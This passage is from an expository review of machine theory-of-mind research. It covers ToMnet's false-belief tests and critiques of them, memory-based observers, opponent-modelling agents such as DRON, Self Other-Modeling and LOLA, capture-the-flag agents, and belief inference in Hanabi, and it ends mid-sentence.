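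$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

This is zero when the swap makes no difference and largest when the two distributions have no action in common.

The agents' next moves often changed when a swap happened within two squares of them, but not when it happened farther away. ToMnet's predictions were also more sensitive to nearby swaps, but they had no sharp boundary at two squares, and it predicted some reaction even to swaps the agent could not have seen. All the agents in this test had the same field of view, so uncertainty about how far an individual agent could see doesn't explain the lack of a sharp boundary. To some extent, ToMnet made the mistake that the Sally-Anne test is meant to detect, because its predictions were affected by information the agent didn't have. It did correctly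 predict that unseen swaps would change the agent's path later on.

The researchers then trained ToMnet on a mix of agents with views ranging from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, so it had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see. Its predictions reflected these differences. A swap four squares away can change the next move of an agent with a 9-by-9 view but is out of sight for an agent with a 3-by-3 view.

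Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on episodes from the same agents in mazes where objects were never swapped, then tested it on swaps. Its curves were qualitatively the same as before, which surprised them more than any other result. They concluded that a theory of mind that includes false beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents with a limited view. They gave no special credit to ToMnet's design, which they considered straightforward.

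Mao and colleagues report a criticism by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

### Predicting the belief itself

A prediction of the next move reveals a belief only if the belief affects that move. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore extended ToMnet to predict beliefs directly, using examples of beliefs they obtained from the agents.

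Each agent's network had an extra output that estimated, at every step, where the star and the four other objects were. For each object it produced 122 probabilities, one for each of the 121 squares and one for the object being absent. The agents learned to make these estimates through training that compared them with the true state of the maze. The estimates did not influence the agents' actions, but both depended on the same memory.

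ToMnet still observed only the agents' behaviour. During training, though, it also had to match their estimates, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = \sum_k \sum_s -b_k(s) \log \hat b_k(s)$$

where $b_k(s)$ is the probability that the agent gave to object $k$ being at location $s$, and $\hat b_k(s)$ is ToMnet's prediction of that probability. When a swap happened in view, ToMnet predicted that the agent's estimate would change, and when it happened out of view, ToMnet predicted that the old estimate would remain. It also learned that agents with a smaller view are more likely to report false beliefs. The boundary between seen and unseen was again soft.

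With an information bottleneck like the one that revealed the wall-followers, the character vectors separated agents by field of view as well as by preferred object. Blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 view were easy to distinguish from the rest, but agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views were hard to tell apart, either because they behaved similarly or because the distinction did little to improve predictions.

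Rabinowitz and colleagues did not expect this method to scale, for two reasons. First, it requires access to other agents' beliefs during training, and outside a simulation nobody can read them at every step. People get only occasional reports from others, though they also have some access to their own mental states, and the researchers thought that this might be enough to learn from. Second, nobody can predict another agent's beliefs about everything. Five objects on 121 squares are manageable, but people can work out what someone believes about almost any subject when they need to. The researchers suggested that a future system might form an abstract summary of another agent's beliefs and use it to answer questions about them.

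### A rule about distance could pass the test

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, question whether a network that passes such tests has learned anything like theory of mind. Training favours any rule that earns a good score, including rules much simpler than the one the researchers intended. Their main example is an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, based on studies of chimpanzees. A subordinate agent learned to go for food when a dominant agent could not see it, and to stay away otherwise. The subordinate could do this without taking the dominant agent's perspective, by using a simple geometric rule about where that agent was, which way it faced and where the food lay.

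Aru and colleagues list ToMnet's false-belief test among tasks that a network might solve by a shortcut, in this case one based on positions and distances. They stress that they have not shown that any of the listed networks did so. For ToMnet, the shortcut could be a rule that changes more than two squares away don't affect an agent's next move. This rule works because an agent's view is a window centred on its own square, and walls don't block it. The agent sees everything within two squares and nothing beyond, so an observer never has to distinguish between what is far away and what the agent can't see.

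The results with mixed populations rule out a single fixed distance, but not a different distance for each agent, which ToMnet could estimate from past episodes.

The objection applies less easily to the ToMnet trained without swaps. It had never seen a distant object move, so it could not have learned from examples that such moves don't affect an agent's behavior. In its training data, the blue object's current position was always the same as its position earlier in the episode, so the network could use either to predict an agent's return to the object. A network that had come to rely on the current position would have failed the swap test.

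A third possibility is that the network relied on neither position. Both measures record how much a swap changes a prediction. If a network bases its next-step predictions mainly on what is near the agent, a distant swap will barely change them, even if the network has no record of where the blue object used to be. If it gives "left" a probability of 0.3 with or without a distant swap, the reduction is zero, as it is for an agent that firmly expects to find the blue object on the left. The belief predictions show that ToMnet can retain an object's old position when trained on belief labels, but not that it does so when trained only on behaviour.

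Researchers have had a similar argument about animals. Great apes have passed a false-belief test that measured where they looked, but Aru and colleagues recount that other researchers asked whether the apes were using simpler cues. Aru and colleagues add that adult humans also use shortcuts when distracted. Some psychologists distinguish between two human systems, one fast and inflexible and the other slower, more flexible and later to develop. If ToMnet uses a shortcut, it may still resemble the fast system. But Aru and colleagues doubt that the later stages of theory of mind, which include understanding false beliefs, can develop in people without language. Deaf children whose parents have not mastered sign language develop theory of mind much later than other children. ToMnet learned without any language, and the swap tests can't show whether that was possible because predicting false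 beliefs in a gridworld requires less than the human ability does or because observation can sometimes replace language.

### Separating distance from sight

Animal experiments offer a way to separate these explanations. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which honeybees visited flowers on a boat in the middle of a lake, then returned to the hive and danced to indicate the location. Other bees did not fly there, but they did when the boat was near the far shore. Perhaps the bees found flowers in the middle of a lake implausible, or perhaps the returning bees smelled of lake water. The experimenters then moved the whole hive to a field and put flowers at the corresponding positions. The bees still preferred the location that matched the shore, even though there was no lake water for the returning bees to smell of.

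The equivalent for an observer network would be a maze where distance and visibility come apart. Walls would block the agent's view, and it could see a long way down an open corridor. The observer would first train on episodes in which no object moves, as in the researchers' own transfer experiment, so that it could learn how walls affect behaviour but not how agents react to swaps. Its predictions after a swap would then depend on what it had learned:

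| What happens to the blue object | An observer that uses distance predicts | An observer that tracks what the agent has seen predicts |
|---|---|---|
| It moves away from a square beside the agent, behind a wall | The agent changes course | The agent goes to the old place |
| It moves seven squares away, in plain view | The agent goes to the old place | The agent changes course |
| It moves far away, and the agent has never seen it | The agent goes to the old place | The agent searches |

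The last case distinguishes a false belief from having no belief. The researchers left this case out of their test on sampled mazes by keeping only episodes in which the agent had already seen its preferred object.

An observer that passed all three might still be using a more elaborate geometric rule that traces lines of sight and records what they have crossed. But such a rule would be computing what the agent has seen, which is a large part of what we mean by tracking its beliefs. A further test is whether the rule also works for something new. Michelson and colleagues give the example of translucent glass, and propose training one set of models with it and another without.

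Aru and colleagues recommend looking inside the network. In a method called probing, researchers train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to identify where the agent thinks the blue object is. If the classifier succeeds, they remove the part of the network that carries this information. If performance doesn't drop, the network probably did not need the information for the task. Changing the stored location from west to east would be a more convincing test. If ToMnet then predicted that the agent would go east, we would have good evidence that its predictions depend on a representation of the agent's belief.

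### A false-belief test that needs a longer memory

The gridworld false-belief tests that followed ToMnet's did not distinguish between these explanations either. Mao and colleagues compare ToMnet's test with two later ones and note that all three work by changing or exchanging positions. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, uses a more demanding test. Its observer has a narrower view than ToMnet had. It sees only the room where the agent is, and the light in that room goes out when the agent leaves.

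In one false-belief task, the agent starts in a room with several keys, walks through a second room with balls that serve only as distractors, and finds a box in a third room. The colour of the box determines which key the agent must fetch. While the agent is on its way back, the keys may change places. When the agent re-enters the first room, the observer can see where the keys are now and has to predict its path. To do this, the observer needs to remember where the keys were at the start and what colour the box was. The agents were scripted to guess where an object might be, go to check, and, once they had seen it, keep believing it was there until they found that it had gone.

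Nguyen and colleagues argued that ToMnet would struggle here because it compresses an agent's history into a summary and loses details from long ago. Their observer, ToMMY, keeps a separate record of each step in the past episodes. It also picks out the ten moments in the current episode that most resemble the present one and uses each as a query, $q$, to search the records. Each record has a key, $k$, a vector that identifies it, and its weight in the search is

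$$w(q, k) = \frac{e^{\cos(q, k)/\beta}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\cos(q, k')/\beta}}$$

Here $\cos(q, k)$ measures how similar the two vectors are, and a small $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. A second step reweights the ten moments themselves, which matters in this task because both necessary facts come from the current episode.

ToMMY's predicted maps of where the agent would go were more accurate than ToMnet's. It gave the most weight to the moments when the agent was in the key room at the start and in the room with the box. When the first step gave too much weight to the distractor room, the second step corrected it.

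These results are good evidence that memory limited ToMnet, but weaker evidence about whether ToMMY models the agent's beliefs. ToMMY could predict the agent's first steps with a rule that the agent goes to where the right key was at the start. This rule works whether or not the keys have moved, and it doesn't require tracking what the agent saw. The observer sees only the rooms that the agent is in, so its memory of the keys comes from a time when the agent was there too. ToMnet's test controls for this better because it includes swaps that the agent can see, and a rule that always used the old positions would fail on those.

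### What an observer needs before it can predict a false belief

The two infant-inspired benchmarks from 2021, BIB and AGENT, do not test false beliefs. Gandhi and colleagues limited BIB to goals and intentions, and described a test of where an agent will look for an object as a natural next step. Shu and colleagues left false beliefs out of AGENT because they wanted to test abilities that children develop before they can pass the Sally-Anne test. Both benchmarks are still relevant because predicting where Sally will look requires knowing that she wants the toy as well as where she thinks it is. The networks tested on BIB that predicted agents would go to the closer object, regardless of the agents' earlier choices, would fail a false-belief test for reasons unrelated to belief.

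BIB also tests whether an observer links a preference to the agent that showed it. After eight trials in which one agent always chooses the same object, the observer should be surprised if this agent picks the other one, but should have no such expectation of a newcomer. The three networks scored 49%, 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. In another task, the agent fetches a key to remove a barrier between it and an object. The observer should then expect the agent to go for the key only when the barrier is in the way. With no barrier, all three networks scored about 99%. When the barrier sometimes blocked the object and sometimes didn't, they scored 47%, 57% and 63%. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks were relying on a simple rule that agents go straight to their goal. That rule is correct when there is no barrier, so the networks would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark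 with only that case.

One of AGENT's four scenarios comes closer to the subject of belief, because the observer must learn from an agent about something the observer can't see. An agent jumps while behind a screen. When the screen falls, the observer should be surprised if there was nothing to jump over. Shu and colleagues' extended ToMnet scored 89% on this scenario after training on every type of trial, close to the 90% of the Bayesian planner and the 92% of a single human observer. When they trained it on this scenario alone and held out one of its two trial types at a time, its average fell to 69%, while the planner's fell to 86%. They made the task easier for both models by removing the screen from the input and filling in the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve.

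The extended ToMnet's accuracy fell the most on trade-offs between effort and reward. In these trials, an agent crosses a moderately difficult obstacle for one object but only an easy one for another, so it must prefer the first object. The network scored 89% with full training and 48% on held-out trial types, while the planner scored 95% and 94%, respectively. Across trial types, the network's accuracy barely correlated with human accuracy (0.06), while the planner's correlated at 0.55.

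The planner also made mistakes. It sometimes predicted that an agent would walk around a low wall when the agent jumped over it, because it had learned the wrong estimate of how much effort jumping took from the training trials. But it could revise its estimates after observing a particular agent, and without this step its accuracy would have dropped by a further 10 to 15%. Its main disadvantage was that the researchers had to build so much into it by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that automates some of this work by proposing a Bayesian model of the agent, adjusting it to fit the problem and using it to infer the agent's beliefs and goals.

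## Agents that model others while acting among them

Unlike an observer network, an agent that plays with others loses reward when it misjudges them, and its own moves change what they do next.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that taking an action in a given state always leads to each possible next state with the same probability. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain when other agents break this assumption. If an opponent's policy $\pi^o$ never changes, the agent can average over it:

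$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{o} \pi^{o}(o \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, o)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state, $a$ the agent's action and $o$ the opponent's action. The opponent is then another source of randomness in the environment, and the agent can learn to play well without modelling the opponent. The average becomes misleading when opponents differ from game to game or learn as they play.

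### A second network for the opponent

He and colleagues responded with the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network, or DRON, which *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the first work to combine deep reinforcement learning with opponent modelling. DRON builds on the Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much total reward each available action will bring. It adds a second network that takes as input a summary of how the opponent has played so far. For a simple soccer game, the researchers chose the features in this summary by hand, including how often the opponent had approached the agent, headed for either goal or stood still, and how often the agent had lost the ball to the opponent.

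One version of DRON joins the outputs of the two networks and computes the action values from both. The other uses several "experts", each with its own estimate $Q_i$ of what every action is worth. The opponent network only decides how much weight $w_i$ each expert gets:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, Q_i(s, a)$$

Suppose one expert assigns a value of 0.8 to advancing and 0.3 to holding back, while another assigns 0.1 and 0.6. If the opponent network gives the first expert a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, advancing has the higher combined value, 0.73 against 0.33. If the first expert's weight drops to 0.2, holding back has the higher value, 0.54 against 0.24. The reward alone trains both the experts and the weights, so no one has to specify what kinds of opponent exist.

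The soccer opponent followed a script and chose at random before each game whether to attack or only defend its goal. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the most an agent can earn.

| Agent | Against an attacker | Against a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Q-network trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Q-network trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
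| DRON with joined networks | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON with experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The ordinary Q-network earned less reward against attackers because it also had to cope with defenders. DRON recovered most of that lost reward but had no advantage against defenders.

The second test was quiz bowl, in which players may buzz in to answer before a question ends. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. The opponent network's inputs were how many questions the opponent had answered, how early they usually buzzed and how often they were wrong. DRON with experts averaged 1.29 points per question, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary Q-network and 0.80 for one that learned without any information about opponents. The difference was largest against people who waited until the last quarter of the question. DRON with experts earned 0.56 points against them, while the other two lost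 1.01 and 1.97 because they buzzed early when they could have waited. These opponents came from logs of online games, so DRON could learn when a person tends to buzz but not how that person would react to its own play.

He and colleagues also tried training the opponent network to predict the opponent's actions or type. This is explicit modelling. If a network learns only from reward, any model it forms of its opponent is implicit. In quiz bowl, predicting actions raised the joined version's score from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the expert version's from 1.29 to 1.00. The researchers concluded that explicit modelling added little here, but thought it would be more useful in games with hidden information, where it is clearer what an agent needs to predict.

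### Using one's own policy to infer a goal

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which two agents see the whole grid but can't communicate, and each has a private goal that affects the reward of both. Its method, Self Other-Modeling, is based on a question written from the agent's point of view: "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?"

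Each agent has a network $f$ that takes the state of the grid from its own position, its own goal and its current guess about the other's goal:

$$(\pi, V) = f(s_{\text{self}},\, z_{\text{self}},\, \tilde z_{\text{other}})$$

The output is a probability for each action, $\pi$, and an estimate of future reward, $V$. To revise its guess, the agent runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped:

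$$\tilde\pi_{\text{other}} = f(s_{\text{other}},\, \tilde z_{\text{other}},\, z_{\text{self}})$$

The network's output gives the probabilities with which the agent itself would act if it were in the other agent's position and had the guessed goal. The agent compares these probabilities with the action the other agent actually took. To reduce the error, it adjusts its guess $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training normally adjusts the weights. After about ten such adjustments, the agent chooses its own next move using the goal that now seems most likely. Its weights change only at the end of the episode, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

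In Self Other-Modeling, the agent's own policy serves the same function as the hand-written planner in Baker and colleagues' Bayesian models. But the method produces a single best guess of the other agent's goal, whereas those models assign a probability to every goal.

The first test was a cooperative coin game with three colours. Each agent's goal was a colour, and both received the reward

$$R = n_A^2 + n_B^2 - n_C^2$$

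where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the coins that the pair collected in the two agents' colours and $n_C$ counts those in the remaining colour. If they have three, three and one, their reward is 17. One more coin in the partner's colour raises it to 24, while one more in the third colour lowers it to 14. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell which of these coins to take.

Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Three kinds of comparison agent collected about equal numbers of the two. Two of these had learned to predict which of five actions the partner would take next, and were right about half the time, but they never learned what the predictions implied about the coins. They had something like what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, as opposed to functional theory of mind. One of the two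 was adapted from DRON, but it used a different learning algorithm and none of the hand-made features, so its failure is weak evidence about DRON as He and colleagues built it.

In a competitive game where two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients, agents using Self Other-Modeling won 75 to 80% of games against the comparison agents. They lost by a large margin to an agent that received its opponent's true goal as an input. Across the three games, the Self Other-Modeling agents identified the other agent's goal in 60 to 80% of episodes, counting only guesses that stayed correct until the end.

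The third game shows the main weakness of the method. One agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to its goal. Until an agent has learned both roles, its own policy is a poor guide to what its partner is doing. The agent took longer to infer goals in this game, and its advantage over the comparison agents was smaller. The same difficulty would arise with any partner that pursues a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way. Raileanu and colleagues left for future work partners that differ from the agent and partners it first meets at test time.

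When the agent swaps the inputs, it also models its partner as already knowing the agent's goal, because it enters its real goal in the slot for the partner's guess. The partner generally doesn't know this goal at the start of an episode. The agents see everything else on the grid, so the only false belief that can arise in these games is a wrong guess about a goal, and the method leaves no way to model a partner who has made one.

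### Shaping what the other agent learns

Self Other-Modeling treats the other agent's goal as unknown but doesn't account for how that agent's policy will change. By contrast, LOLA, the method introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), takes the opponent's rewards as given and accounts for how the opponent will learn.

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ be the discounted reward that agent 1 can expect. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, adjusts $\theta^1$ in whatever direction raises $V^1$ while treating $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it will get after its opponent's next learning step:

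$$V^1(\theta^1,\, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The opponent's step $\Delta\theta^2$ follows the gradient of the opponent's own reward, with a step size of $\eta$. This gradient depends on $\theta^1$, so agent 1 can influence what the opponent learns by changing its own policy. For small steps, LOLA's update is approximately

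$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

where $\delta$ is agent 1's step size. The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's policy with how far agent 1 can steer that change.

The main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Foerster and colleagues described each policy by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

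A simplified version shows why the extra term matters. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after its opponent defects and with probability $a + k$ after its opponent cooperates, so $k$ measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. The opponent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Over many rounds, and without discounting, the average rewards are

$$V^1 = -2 - (a + kq) + 2q, \qquad V^2 = -2 - q + 2(a + kq)$$

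The opponent's gradient is $\partial V^2/\partial q = 2k - 1$, so it learns to cooperate only if $k$ is above one half. A naive agent 1 won't get there, because its own gradient for $k$ is $-q$: each act of reciprocity costs it something now, and it ignores the effect on what the opponent learns. For a LOLA agent, the gradient becomes

$$-q + 2\eta(2 - k)$$

With $k = 0$, $q = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, this is 3.5 instead of −0.5, so the agent learns to reciprocate. The extra term leaves the gradient for $a$ at −1, because unconditional cooperation gives the opponent no reason to change. LOLA therefore pushes agent 1 towards cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. This is the core of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

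The full experiments had a similar outcome. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to constant cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. In a tournament against older learning algorithms, LOLA earned the most in the prisoner's dilemma but finished around the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

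### What LOLA has to know about its opponent

To compute these updates exactly, a LOLA agent needs its opponent's policy parameters, which an opponent would rarely reveal. It also needs exact formulas for both players' expected rewards. Foerster and colleagues removed the second requirement by estimating the gradients from sampled games, and two LOLA agents still averaged −1.17. To remove the first, they had the agent fit a copy of its opponent's policy to the actions $u^2_t$ it had observed:

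$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta^2}(u^2_t \mid s_t)$$

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested this in another game with coins, in which a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 point for taking any coin and lose 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to the opponent's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they used fitted copies of the opponent instead, the figure was about 60%. If ignoring colour gives 50%, the fitted copies preserved only about a third of the improvement.

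The fitted version still uses the opponent's rewards to compute $V^2$ and assumes that the opponent learns by following its gradient. It infers only the opponent's current policy from behaviour. It also models change only between episodes, since both policies stay fixed until an episode ends. It therefore does not help an agent that has to work out during a single game what its partner wants.

The assumption about learning fails when two LOLA agents meet, because each expects the other to be naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. As a result, LOLA can push a pair of agents away from policies where their learning should have settled. Assuming that the opponent is also a LOLA agent leads to the same regress that makes nested beliefs take so much computation, and Foerster and colleagues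 found no benefit from going one level up. When one of two LOLA agents made this assumption, the pair's averages fell from −1.04 each to −1.14 and −1.17. *LOQA* (2024) describes two other repairs. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees, while COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent.

### What capture-the-flag agents represent about other players

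DRON, Self Other-Modeling and LOLA all have a component designed to model another agent. *BRExIt* (2022) describes how later work merged DRON's two networks into one, which raises the question of whether an agent needs a dedicated component. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence from agents that had none.

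The agents played capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Each agent saw only the pixels on its screen and the game points, and could not communicate with its teammate. The researchers trained 30 agents together, as one another's teammates and opponents, for about 450,000 games.

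To find out what an agent had learned, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently. They applied each question to five points in time, from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. They counted the agent as knowing a feature if a linear classifier could predict it accurately enough from the agent's internal state.

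Some of the agents' knowledge concerned other players. One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games, this information was spread across many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. Another neuron showed whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. The agents learned about their own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about their teammate's situation. Training did not reward the agents for making such facts readable.

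Knowing who holds a flag doesn't require a model of another mind, because it is a fact about the game and the screen displayed the status of the flags to every player. The researchers examined which parts of the image affected a neuron that indicated an opponent was holding a flag. The neuron responded to the opponent carrying the flag and later to the on-screen display, which it can do without representing anything the opponent believes or intends. To test whether the agents represented beliefs or intentions, the researchers would have needed to probe cases where players have different information, such as when a teammate heads for a flag without knowing it has moved. The probes also can't show whether the agents used the information the probes detected.

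The agents' behaviour is ambiguous too. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, which looks like cooperation. By the end, they had mostly stopped doing this, although they were stronger players.

### Why a high reward is not enough

Jaderberg and colleagues' agents beat strong human players, and a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Part of this advantage came from quick and accurate tagging. The agents hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to an opponent who came into view in 258 milliseconds, less than half the time humans took. The agents still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, so tagging did not explain the whole advantage. But the rest could have come from better navigation of the maps just as easily as from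 understanding other players.

Two professional games testers initially earned less reward than the agents, but after six hours of practice on a single complex map, they could beat a pair of agents consistently. They had built a model of their opponents by studying the agents' preferred routes and drawing maps of them, and they coordinated by voice to avoid those routes. The agents could not learn from one game to the next how these two people played, because their training was over. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

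The LOLA results give a different reason for caution. The model of the opponent is part of the learning rule, and only a policy of five probabilities remains after training. If these amount to tit-for-tat, the agent copies its opponent's last move. A programmer could write the same strategy in a few lines, and it would earn the same reward without any modelling of the opponent. In the soccer game, the ordinary Q-network had no component for modelling opponents, yet it earned 0.498 against defenders, almost as much as the specialist's 0.504.

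Comparing rewards is more informative when others' hidden states matter in the game and the agents differ only in their access to those states. Raileanu and colleagues came close to this by comparing their agents with one that had no model of its partner and one that was given the partner's true goal. In SymmToM, a symmetric gridworld from 2022, every agent can move, act and observe the others. Cuzzolin describes it as an environment in which agents improve their chances of success by gaining theory of mind. Even there, an agent with a modelling component might do better because it has a larger network or an additional training signal, so testing its predictions is still the most direct check.

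Researchers seldom test predictions of how real people will respond to a chosen action. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined the main evaluations in 106 works on predicting or responding to others. Forty measured whether the system succeeded at its task. Only nine measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or experimenter had selected, and only two of those also scored a prediction of the response. Jiang and Wang caution that their sample doesn't show how common the problem is across the field, and that good predictions don't guarantee good results. In one of the two works, a 2014 study of an educational game by Mandel and colleagues, a model predicted learners' responses better, but the teaching policy chosen with it performed worse.

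Jiang and Wang's reason for insisting on selected actions is also relevant to what an agent can learn by acting. In recorded negotiations, people may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model trained on those records can learn that concessions come before agreements without learning whether a concession would help. In Jiang and Wang's notation, the records show $P(Y \mid h, a)$, the probability of response $Y$ after history $h$ and action $a$. But a negotiator needs $P(Y \mid h, \text{do}(a))$, the probability if it chooses $a$ itself.

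An observer network has the same problem if the agents it watches act on information it can't see. An agent that learns by acting can avoid this problem by trying different actions in the same situation and seeing what follows. DRON did this in the soccer game, where it chose its action at random 30% of the time at the start of training and 10% later. What an agent learns this way still depends on the agents it plays with. The scripted soccer opponent could respond to the agent's moves, but its strategy was set before each game began.

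## Inferring hidden cards from a partner's actions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five people in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, the ones they most need to know about. In soccer and capture the flag, by contrast, an agent could play well by reacting to what it saw. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* because they thought it depends heavily on reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called it "entirely focused on theory of mind". Within a few years, agents came close to the maximum score, so Hanabi is a good test of whether a high score requires theory of mind.

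The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players work together to build a stack for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, so the maximum is 25. On their turn, a player does one of three things:

- They can play a card. If it doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives.
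- They can discard a card, which earns the team a hint token. The team starts with eight tokens and can never have more than that.
- They can spend a token to tell another player which of their cards have a particular colour or rank. "Your first and third cards are red" is a legal hint, and it implies that the player's other cards aren't red.

A team that loses all three lives scores zero. Otherwise the game ends when all five stacks are complete, or when everyone has had one more turn after somebody draws the last card.

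### Asking why a partner gave a hint

Players get too few hints to identify every card. Bard and colleagues worked out that a team can discard at most 17 cards and still get a perfect score. Each discard earns a hint token, so with the eight starting tokens and the four earned by completing stacks, the team can give at most 29 hints. Fully identifying a card generally takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank, and there are 25 cards to play. A single hint can apply to several cards, but this doesn't make up the difference.

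Players therefore have to get more out of a hint than its literal content. They can learn more from a thoughtful player's hint than from the same hint given at random, because the thoughtful player had a reason for choosing it over the alternatives. Bard and colleagues give an example from a four-player game. Let's call two of the players Ana and Ben, with Ben's turn coming right after Ana's. Ben holds a red 1, which he could play, and a yellow 1, which is useless because a yellow 1 is already on the table. If Ana points out his 1s, he won't know which to play. If she points out his red card instead, he doesn't learn its rank, but he can reason that she probably wouldn't have mentioned it unless he could play it.

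Ana can do even better with a move called the finesse. She gives a hint to Cleo instead of Ben, telling her that one of Cleo's cards is a 2. The card is the red 2, which doesn't fit yet because nobody has played the red 1. Cleo doesn't know its colour, so she assumes it is the white 2, which would fit, and intends to play it. Ben can see Cleo's hand and realises that she is about to make a mistake. He knows that Ana can see this too, so her hint makes sense only if he holds the red 1 and can play it before Cleo's turn. He plays his newest card, which is the usual place for the red 1 in a finesse, and Cleo can then play her red 2, so the team places two cards using one token.

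Ben's reasoning resembles the Sally-Anne test, because he has to predict how Cleo will act on a false belief. He then has to infer what Ana can see in his hand from her willingness to create that belief. But players who have agreed on the finesse don't need to reason this way. They can follow a rule of playing their newest card whenever a hint is about to make the next player misplay. Bard and colleagues think people do use theory of mind to learn the game, though they admit this is hard to quantify. Their evidence is that even complete beginners signal playable cards and act on partial hints in their first game.

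### A belief that every player can compute

A player could make these inferences with Bayes' rule, using the partner's policy in place of the hand-written planner from the food-truck experiment. But the partner chooses hints based on what they think the player believes, so the inference again involves nested beliefs, which require heavy computation.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the nesting with a public belief, a probability distribution over the hidden cards that follows only from what all players can see:

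$$\mathcal{B}_t = P(f^{\text{pri}}_t \mid f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t})$$

Here $f^{\text{pri}}_t$ stands for the hidden cards at time $t$, and $f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t}$ for all public events up to then, including hints, plays and discards. Because all players apply the same procedure to the same public information, they compute the same distribution and don't have to guess each other's.

An agent that relied only on the public belief would ignore the cards it can see in its partner's hand. The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, solves this problem by choosing a complete instruction for the turn instead of a single action. BAD works like a coach who follows the game but can't see anyone's cards. Before Ana's turn, the coach announces, "If Ben's newest card is playable, give him a red hint. If not, discard." Ana looks at Ben's hand and follows the instruction. Ben has heard it too, so if he gets a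 red hint, he knows that his newest card is playable, whatever its colour.

In BAD, a neural network plays the part of the coach. The instruction, $\hat\pi$, maps every private observation $f^a$ that the acting player might have to an action. When the player takes action $u^a$, everyone updates the public belief:

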